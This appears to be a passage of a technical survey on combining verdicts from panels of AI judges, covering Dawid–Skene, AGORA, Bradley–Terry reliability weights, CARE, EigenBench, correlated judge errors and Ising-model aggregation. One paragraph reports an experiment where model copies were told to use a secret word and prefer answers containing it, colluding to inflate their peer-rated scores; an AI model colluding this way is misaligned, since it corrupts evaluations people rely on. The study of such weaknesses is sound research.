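Labelling the flagged cases first finds more bad ones but doesn't solve this problem. In 10,000 cases, the same judge would flag 80 of the 100 bad cases and 495 good ones. An evaluator who can label 1,000 cases could label all 575 flagged cases and a random 425 of the rest. That random sample would contain, on average, only one of the 20 bad cases the judge missed. Flags from other judges can help find these missed cases, unless all the judges miss the same ones.

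The evaluator can also create bad cases. A set of 100 would reduce the standard error to 4 points, but these cases may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make every judge look more reliable than it is.

Altered copies of ordinary items can provide further evidence about the judges without new labels. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) changes an item's formatting, length or order of presentation while trying to keep its quality the same, and gives less weight to judges whose scores move. It uses human labels only to choose the alterations and tune the settings. The resulting panel, which also corrects the judges' scores, beat a plain average on all 12 datasets tested. This method can expose judges that reward polish, but even a judge unaffected by polish may miss most sabotage.

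## Experiments with AI judges weighted by agreement, without labels

Without labelled items, the only evidence about a judge is how its verdicts compare with the other judges' verdicts. Under one strong assumption, this is enough to estimate each judge's accuracy.

Suppose judges A and B vote pass or fail, are equally accurate on good and bad items, and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> determine their agreement rate *a*<sub>AB</sub>:

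2*a*<sub>AB</sub> − 1 = (2*p*<sub>A</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>B</sub> − 1)

Agreement rates among three judges give three equations for their three unknown accuracies, whereas two judges give only one equation for two unknowns. If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, their accuracies are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. To choose between these solutions, the evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

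### The Dawid–Skene procedure

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It alternates between estimating the correct verdicts from the judges' accuracies and estimating the accuracies from the verdicts. In the example below, four judges vote on eight items. The table shows four of the items, and the other four have the opposite votes. The last four columns give the estimated probability that each item deserves to pass.

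| Item | A | B | C | D | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each item's starting probability of being good is the share of judges who voted to pass it. The procedure then treats these probabilities as fractional labels. They add up to 4 over all eight items, equivalent to four good items. Judge A voted to pass items 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 3, so A's estimated accuracy on good items is 3/4, or 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.75 for B and 0.625 for C and D. Because the votes are balanced, each judge's estimated accuracy is the same on bad items as on good ones.

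Next, the procedure recalculates each item's probability from these accuracies. On item 4, the pass votes from A and B each multiply the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the fail votes from C and D each divide them by 0.625/0.375, or 1.67. The odds become 3.24, a probability of 0.76, so item 4, which was a tie under equal votes, now passes.

Repeating the two steps raises the estimated accuracy of A and B to 0.88, then 0.98, and finally 1. The estimates for C and D fall to 0.5, so their votes end up with no influence.

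The formula for the odds multiplies the judges' evidence together, which is valid only if the judges err independently once the true verdict is fixed. If one judge gets a bad item wrong, another judge must be no more or less likely to get it wrong too. In the example, A and B agree on every item, as two excellent judges would, but so would two copies of one mediocre model. The procedure rates A and B as excellent only because the independence assumption rules out their being copies.

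The method also needs a lot of data when judges give scores, because it estimates each judge's probability of giving every possible score at every true quality level. On a five-point scale, that makes 20 free probabilities per judge, or 100 for a panel of five. With fifty items, the panel provides only 250 ratings for estimating them.

### How AGORA models ratings

Ahn's method, AGORA, needs fewer parameters because it treats the scale as ordered. It borrows a model from educational testing in which an item has a hidden quality θ and the probability that a judge gives it a score of at least *k* is

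P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β<sub>k</sub>)))

The thresholds β<sub>k</sub> describe how strict the judge is, and the discrimination α describes how sharply its scores rise with quality. Suppose two judges both have a threshold of 1 for giving a 4 or better. The judge with α = 2 gives at least a 4 to 27% of average items (θ = 0) and 73% of good ones (θ = 1). For the judge with α = 0.2, the shares are 27% and 31%, so its score barely depends on quality.

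On a five-point scale, each judge has one discrimination and four thresholds, which makes 5 parameters instead of 20. AGORA alternates between estimating the qualities and estimating the judges' parameters, as Dawid–Skene does. Other things being equal, a judge's influence on the final score is roughly proportional to the square of its discrimination, α². AGORA also estimates how strongly criteria such as coherence and relevance are correlated, so ratings on one criterion can inform the estimate on another.

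### How many items AGORA needs

AGORA's break-even theorem follows the same logic as the break-even for weights fitted to labels. Accuracy here means the squared correlation between the panel's scores and true quality. AGORA loses about κ/*N* of accuracy by estimating its parameters from *N* items. The plain mean's accuracy is below the best possible by a fixed amount Δ, however many items there are. AGORA is therefore more accurate than the plain mean when *N* exceeds κ/Δ.

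To see what determines Δ, Ahn uses a simpler model in which a judge's reliability is the correlation between its ratings and true quality. Let δ be the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities divided by their average. When δ is small, the break-even number is approximately

*N*<sub>c</sub> = κ<sub>0</sub> / (τδ²)

where κ<sub>0</sub> and τ depend only on the number of judges and their average reliability. The square appears because the best weights move away from equality roughly in proportion to δ and, as with weights fitted to labels, the loss from equal weights grows with the square of that distance. The cost of estimation hardly changes.

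For five judges with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, δ is 0.236 and the formula gives a break-even number of about 27 items. If the reliabilities range only from 0.5 to 0.7, δ halves and the break-even number rises to about 109. With the wider range, the best possible accuracy is 0.793 and the plain mean reaches 0.744. In 4,000 simulated datasets, AGORA beat the mean 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% with 100.

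An evaluator can estimate the spread without labels, again assuming independent errors. In a panel of five, each judge's average correlation with the other four has a relative spread across judges of about three quarters of δ. If all the judges agree with the rest about equally often, learning weights from agreement will gain little.

Ahn also proves that AGORA is at least as efficient as Dawid–Skene when both models are correct. With two categories, as in pass-or-fail voting, a version of AGORA with discrete quality levels has no advantage over Dawid–Skene. In Ahn's example with five categories, Dawid–Skene eventually needs about 12 times as many items as AGORA to reach the same accuracy.

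### AGORA on 100 panels

To test AGORA on real judges, Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panels scored 1,600 summaries from SummEval, 360 dialogue responses from Topical-Chat and 19,725 English-to-German translations from WMT22. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings for sets of 50 items and for the full benchmarks.

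| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Mean without least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
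| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks with 50 items but better on all three with every item, which is consistent with estimation error causing its poor results on small sets. AGORA beat the mean at both sizes, in at least 95% of the panels on each benchmark.

AGORA's gains are small, between 0.005 and 0.027, and simpler methods achieve part of them. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others and averaging the rest achieved about three quarters of AGORA's gain on SummEval, but less than a third on Topical-Chat. This method did slightly better than AGORA on WMT22 with 50 items. The trimmed mean achieved 60% to 67% of the gain on SummEval and less than a quarter on Topical-Chat, but it scored below the plain mean on WMT22 with 50 items.

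Unequal weights also account for only part of AGORA's improvement. Of the 0.027 gain on SummEval with 50 items, 0.009 came from correcting for how each judge uses the scale, 0.013 from the discriminations and 0.005 from the links between criteria.

The weights matter much more if some judges are useless. Ahn added eight judges that scored at random to panels of five or seven and tested them on 50 SummEval items. The plain mean's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's fell only from 0.550 to 0.548. An evaluator who cannot check the judges first may benefit more from protection against a useless judge than from the small gain on a panel without one.

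### Reliability in pairwise rankings

Many panels compare two outputs at a time instead of scoring each one. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a strength *s* and makes the probability of preferring output *i* to output *j* depend on the gap between their strengths. Two papers from 2026 add a reliability parameter γ for each judge:

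P(judge prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)))

When the gap is 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the stronger output 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time. Both papers estimate the strengths and the judges' parameters together, using only the comparisons.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call their version BT-σ, where σ is 1/γ. Their judges were eight small open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of a plain vote, they used each judge's probability of preferring one output over the other. The third benchmark, NovelEval, tests judgments of how relevant a passage is to a question. The table shows the average rank correlation with human judgments.

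| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal judges | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley–Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging on the first two benchmarks came from fitting a Bradley–Terry ranking, which also works when judges are weighted equally. The reliability parameters added between 0.011 and 0.016. On SummEval and Topical-Chat, the weighted panel barely beat its strongest single judge, although identifying that judge would normally require labels. The NovelEval figures use only 7 of the benchmark's 21 questions, because Qian and colleagues excluded those on which the judges' preferences were nearly random.

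Ahn tested a similar model on the 100 panels, using comparisons derived from their scores. Reliability parameters raised the correlation by 0.011 to 0.015 on SummEval and Topical-Chat. On WMT22, they made almost no difference with 50 items and lowered the correlation by 0.010 on the full set.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use plain votes and add confidence intervals for the ranking. In their simulations, treating unequal judges as equal also biases the estimated strengths. Adding more comparisons narrows the confidence intervals without removing this bias, so the intervals contain the true strengths less and less often.

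The comparison with human rankings used ten AI judges and 20 models from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbot answers. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for the unweighted one. Both were close to the human ranking. With 20 models, three swaps between neighbouring models would produce a correlation of 0.9955. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first and the unweighted ranking put it third, but its weighted score of 0.728 was almost equal to Claude-v1's 0.725.

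In a separate experiment with 45 models and up to 16 judges, Xu and colleagues found that the weighted method needed fewer comparisons to reach a stable ranking, though its advantage shrank as they added judges and comparisons. They compared each method with its own result on the full data, so the experiment measures how quickly the rankings settle, not how well they match human preferences. Qian and colleagues did compare the methods with people, and found no clear trend in the gap as the jury grew. BT-σ's lead over equal weighting was 0.021 with two judges, zero with three, 0.029 with five and 0.014 with eight. The test used only one selection of judges at each size, so differences between the selections could hide a trend.

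### When the majority shares a bias

All these methods give more weight to judges who agree with a pattern in the panel's verdicts, and that pattern may be a shared mistake. Suppose five judges compare pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Judges A, B and C respond mostly to length and pick the longer answer 90% of the time. Judges D and E pick the better answer 90% of the time. Each judge departs from its tendency independently of the others.

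| Judges | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by Dawid–Skene | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 58% | about 90% | 2.2 each |
| D, E | 90% | about 59% | 0.35 each |

The estimates are almost exactly reversed. A, B and C agree with one another so often that the procedure treats the longer answer as the correct one, and it rates D and E as unreliable because they often choose the shorter answer. More items would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. A simple majority vote is right on 68.5% of pairs, because D and E win whenever they agree and at least one of the other three votes with them. With the learned weights, D and E together cannot outweigh even one of the others, and accuracy falls to 59.4%.

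If three judges follow quality and two follow length, the same procedure raises accuracy from 90.5% under a majority vote to 97.2%. But the votes have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, because quality and length have only swapped roles. The evaluator therefore can't determine from the votes alone which case applies.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that BT-σ rewards internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority, so a consistent minority can gain weight. Inconsistency shows mainly in cycles, where a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The learned reliabilities correlated strongly with consistency (0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat) but less strongly with the judges' accuracy (0.72 and 0.67). A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so rewarding consistency does not guard against this bias.

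The positive results above suggest that quality was usually the strongest pattern the judges had in common on those benchmarks. An evaluator has less reason to expect this on tasks where all current models miss the same flaws.

### Separating quality from shared biases

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to model the judges' shared biases directly. They assume that several hidden factors influence the scores: the quality of the answer, and confounders, such as length or style, that shift many judges' scores at once.

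CARE first measures which judges' scores are still correlated after controlling for all the other judges. It separates these correlations into direct links between a few pairs of judges and the effects of a small number of hidden factors that influence many judges. One version, CARE-SVD, then weights the judges by how strongly their scores depend on the factor it identifies as quality. Another version, CARE-Tensor, is designed for categorical verdicts. It uses the direct links to divide the judges into three groups whose verdicts should be independent given the hidden factors, then estimates those factors from how the groups' verdicts vary together.

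CARE must still identify which factor is quality. By default it picks the strongest one, because quality should influence more judges than any bias does. In the five-judge example, CARE could in principle separate length from quality, but the default would then choose length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify quality when this rule may fail. In the example, this would take only a few labels on pairs that the two factors rank differently, far fewer than are needed to estimate a weight for every judge.

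The CARE experiments used 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline figure of 26.8% less error is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, where the plain average was already much better than the vote. Compared with the plain average, CARE reduced the error by 9% on that dataset and by 5% to 33% across the six.

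The other six datasets consist of toxicity labels (CivilComments) and preferences. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
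| SHP | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD lost to it on three. Dawid–Skene lost to the average on four, and was about 17 percentage points worse on the two PKU datasets. One would expect a loss that large if a group of judges shared a bias, though the results don't show what the judges had in common.

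Answer length seems to be one of the confounders. On a set of peer reviews, the first confounder CARE found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, but on PKU-SAFER the correlation was only 0.12. Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on a 2024 dataset by Chen and co-authors, who had added emojis or a fake citation to answers without changing their meaning. On a ten-point scale, the emojis moved the plain average by 0.51 points and CARE's score by 0.38. The fake citation moved the plain average by 0.33 points and CARE's score by 0.23.

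CARE needs a fairly large panel and many items to separate the factors. In Ahn's tests with five judges, it matched the plain mean on SummEval with 50 items and did worse on the other two benchmarks. On the full benchmarks it beat the mean by 0.003 to 0.016, less than AGORA did.

### When the judges are also the contestants

Some rankings use the same models as judges and contestants, and give more weight to the verdicts of models that rank highly. Full Triplet Ranking, which Dhurandhar and co-authors proposed in 2024, is one example. As Xu and colleagues describe it, each model has a reputation based on how often it wins, and that reputation determines its weight when it judges others.

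Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use this idea to measure how well models follow a written set of values, such as kindness. Models answer everyday questions, and other models compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. From these comparisons, EigenBench estimates a trust *T*<sub>ij</sub> for each pair, which is roughly how often judge *i* would pick model *j*'s answer as the best. Each judge's trust adds up to 1. The final scores *t* satisfy

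*t*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>*T*<sub>ij</sub>

so a model scores well if models that score well trust it. The formula comes from EigenTrust, an algorithm for rating computers in a file-sharing network. The calculation starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

Suppose three models trust one another as follows.

| Judge | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
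|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| EigenTrust | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Z ranks second with equal weights because its judgments strongly favor its own answers. EigenTrust gives Z's judgments less weight because X and Y rate Z poorly, and Z drops to third.

The scores are defined in terms of themselves, but this causes no mathematical problem because only one set of scores satisfies the formula. The more serious circularity is the assumption that a model that behaves well also judges well. Chang and colleagues adopt this as a key premise and note that whether it holds probably depends on the trait. For example, kind models may be better at recognising kindness, while plain-spoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

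Chang and colleagues checked the method on GPQA, the science test, which has known correct answers. Fifteen models chose between one another's answers without seeing the answer key, and the resulting ranking was 12 neighbouring swaps away from the true one, out of a possible 105. This is good evidence that models can rank one another on such questions, but weak evidence for unequal weights. Chang and colleagues did not compare the result with equal weighting, and the learned weights were nearly equal anyway, ranging from 0.048 to 0.076, where equal weights would all be 0.067.

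Peer-derived trust is also vulnerable to a group of models that favour one another. Chang and colleagues instructed copies of one model to use a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number increased from one to five, although the three ordinary models kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. EigenBench can limit this effect by reserving a fixed share of the trust for human judges, whose weight does not depend on how the models rate them.

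## Measurements of shared errors among AI judges

Weights learned from agreement fail when the judges share a mistake, and even weights learned from labels can't correct an item that every judge gets wrong. How often this happens depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, which researchers can measure on items with known answers.

### From error correlation to effective votes

For each judge, the evaluator writes a 1 for every labelled item the judge got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two judges' columns is φ (phi). If the judges are wrong on shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the items, and both are wrong on a share *p*<sub>12</sub>, then

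φ = (*p*<sub>12</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If they err independently, both are wrong on 9% of items and φ, the correlation between their errors, is 0. If both are wrong on 18%, φ is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.43.

The Kish formula, which comes from survey statistics, turns the average φ into an effective number of votes. Suppose *k* judges each have error variance σ², and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

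(σ² / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Doubling the panel to 18 judges with the same average φ would raise this number only to 2.35. It stays below 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, for a panel of any size.

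The effective number of votes describes the variance of the average error, but it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. Every φ is 0, so the formula gives three effective votes. But the majority is right 75% of the time if the number of wrong judges is always one or three, and only 25% of the time if it is always zero or two.

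Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap among 67 models solving mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, but a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but the rate of complete failure matters because it limits the accuracy of any vote, weighted or not, that returns one of the models' answers.

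### Earlier findings on hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

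Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company. The researchers then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and it tended to overrate models from its own company most. Averaging several judges removes little of this bias if they all make the same mistakes.

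### The nine-judge study

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on four datasets. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Three of the datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, had 100 human labels per item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth dataset was RewardBench, the test of paired responses.

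To measure the effect of the shared errors, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation treated easy, medium and hard items separately, because judges that just find the same items hard will also show correlated errors. The table uses 1,000 items per dataset.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
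| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The majority vote fell short of the simulated independent panel by 6.8 to 22.0 percentage points. On MNLI, the three difficulty levels explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, and ten levels explained 13.5%.

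When all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators chose the "correct" label. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

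Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three language datasets. This comparison favors people, because a mistake that most of them share is counted as the correct answer.

### Why the accuracy weights changed so little

Kohli concludes that better weighting can't overcome correlated errors, but the accuracy-weighted vote was a weak test of this. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If weights are proportional to accuracy, the weights of the four best judges total 2.78 and those of the five worst total 3.30, so four judges can never outvote five. Such weights can do little more than break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine judges choosing between two answers can't tie, the weighted vote scored the same as the majority vote.

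Giving all the weight to the top-scoring judge is also a learned weighting, and on SNLI it would have beaten the majority vote by 6.5 points. The evaluator needs labels to find that judge, and Kohli chose it using the same items that measured its accuracy. Choosing the top scorer among nine equally good judges this way would inflate its score by about 1.5 points. Luck could therefore explain a good part of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI, but not most of the lead on SNLI.

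The correlation-based weights are calculated with the inverse-matrix formula from forecast combination. They scored 1.4 points above majority vote on RewardBench but 2.5 points below it on AlphaNLI. This instability is unsurprising, since the formula requires estimates of 36 pairwise correlations for nine judges.

### Newer and more varied judges

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors in the nine-judge panel. On MNLI, the average error correlation (φ) was only 0.047 higher within a model family than across families, although the within-family figure comes from just two pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

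The judges in that study are now old, but newer ones seem to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Average φ | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
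| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the highest accuracy, because its individual judges were much better. Mixing strong and weak models produced the highest number of effective votes, since the average φ between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. But on another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

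The benefit of mixing families also varies by task. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels online shopping products, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The average φ was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel had about 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found more correlation within families than across them on one dataset, but less on another.

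Even a clear fall in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Two judges with the same error rate *p* and error correlation φ are both wrong on a share *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*) of items. If each is wrong on 20%, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each error rate to 15% while leaving φ at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read from the internal activity of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

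Judges of different kinds can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On Jev's most confident errors, ordinary language-model judges repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%. Some of these errors may be disagreements with the human graders over how strict to be, which would make several judges look wrong in the same way.

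### Weights that account for dependence

The log-odds weights for votes assume that judges err independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop this assumption by borrowing a model from the physics of magnets. The probability of a pattern of votes on a good item is proportional to

exp(Σ<sub>j</sub> *h*<sub>j</sub>*J*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>j<k</sub> *W*<sub>jk</sub>*J*<sub>j</sub>*J*<sub>k</sub>)

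Here *J*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if judge *j* votes to pass the item and 0 otherwise, and *h*<sub>j</sub> describes how readily that judge passes items. A positive *W*<sub>jk</sub> makes judges *j* and *k* more likely to vote "pass" together. Bad items have their own values of *h* and may have their own values of *W*.

The odds that an item is good depend on the ratio of the probability for good items to the probability for bad items. If *W* is the same for good and bad items, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the right weights are no longer each judge's own log-odds of being right.

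For example, suppose judge A has accuracy 0.8, judge B has accuracy 0.7, judge C is a copy of B, and half of all items are good. A votes to fail an item, while B and C vote to pass it. An evaluator who treats all three as independent calculates the odds that the item is good as (0.7/0.3)² × (0.2/0.8) = 1.36, or a 58% chance, and passes it. Counting B and C as one judge gives odds of 0.58, or a 37% chance, so the item fails. The correct weights give B and C each half of the log-odds weight that B would have alone.

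Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which the true probability is 3.8% but assuming independence gives 96.8%. The evaluator knows exactly how often each judge passes good and bad items, so the whole error comes from ignoring the dependence. The case is artificial, though, because two of its three judges are usually wrong.

If *W* differs between good and bad items, the pair terms remain and a weighted vote is generally no longer the best rule. Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with two judges who tend to agree on bad items and disagree on good ones. Suppose B and C each pass half of the good items and half of the bad ones, but agree on 90% of bad items and only 10% of good ones. A third judge, A, has accuracy 0.8. If all three pass an item, A's vote multiplies the odds that it is good by 4, and the agreement between B and C divides them by 9. The chance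 that the item is good is then only 31%, so the panel should fail it even though every judge passed it.

Tests on real data used ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The evaluator fitted every learned rule without labels, on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Task | Majority vote | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same *W* | Ising, different *W* |
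|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

Allowing for dependence improved the results of the learned weights by 7 to 9 points, far more than any weighting of the nine-judge panel gained over a majority vote. Nearly all the improvement came from the version with the same *W*, which is still a weighted vote. Letting *W* differ added about one point on two tasks but lost half a point on the third. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that regression terms for pairs of judges didn't help.

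An evaluator with enough labels may not need an Ising model, because a logistic regression on all the votes fits the weights together, which corrects for overlapping judges. Without labels, the Ising model has to infer the right answers from the votes, so a bias shared by most judges can mislead it too. The majority vote's 56.1% on summaries, about half of which were accurate, suggests that most judges leaned heavily towards one verdict. Some of the gain on summaries therefore probably comes from moving the pass mark.

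### Better verdicts and better probabilities

Kohli found that the best judge matched or beat the full panel on accuracy. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li found that the full panel gave better probabilities than a few selected judges. These results are compatible, because extra judges can show which verdicts are doubtful without changing any of them.

In Kohli's data, the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous MNLI items and 63.1% of the others. If the evaluator reports 72% confidence in every verdict, the log loss is 0.593. Reporting 90.9% confidence when the judges are unanimous and 63.1% when they are not lowers the log loss to 0.546 without changing any verdict. This is firmer evidence that disagreement is informative than Li's calibrated figures, which may be unrealistically low.

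A panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its best judge even when the other judges are useful. An ideal rule could give no weight to an unhelpful judge, whether or not that judge's errors are correlated with the others', but a majority vote gives every judge equal weight.

### The limits of reweighting

When judges are equally accurate, correlated errors justify unequal weights only if some judges share more errors than others. Judges that largely duplicate one another should then split a single weight, even if each has an excellent record.

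The right rule also depends on which judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which verdicts to keep. Discounting agreement between correlated judges worked better when most of the panel shared an error, while counting only the supporting judges outside the correlated group worked better when the errors were concentrated in a small group. They then used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose among these methods and voting for eight tests of factual accuracy, and the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.

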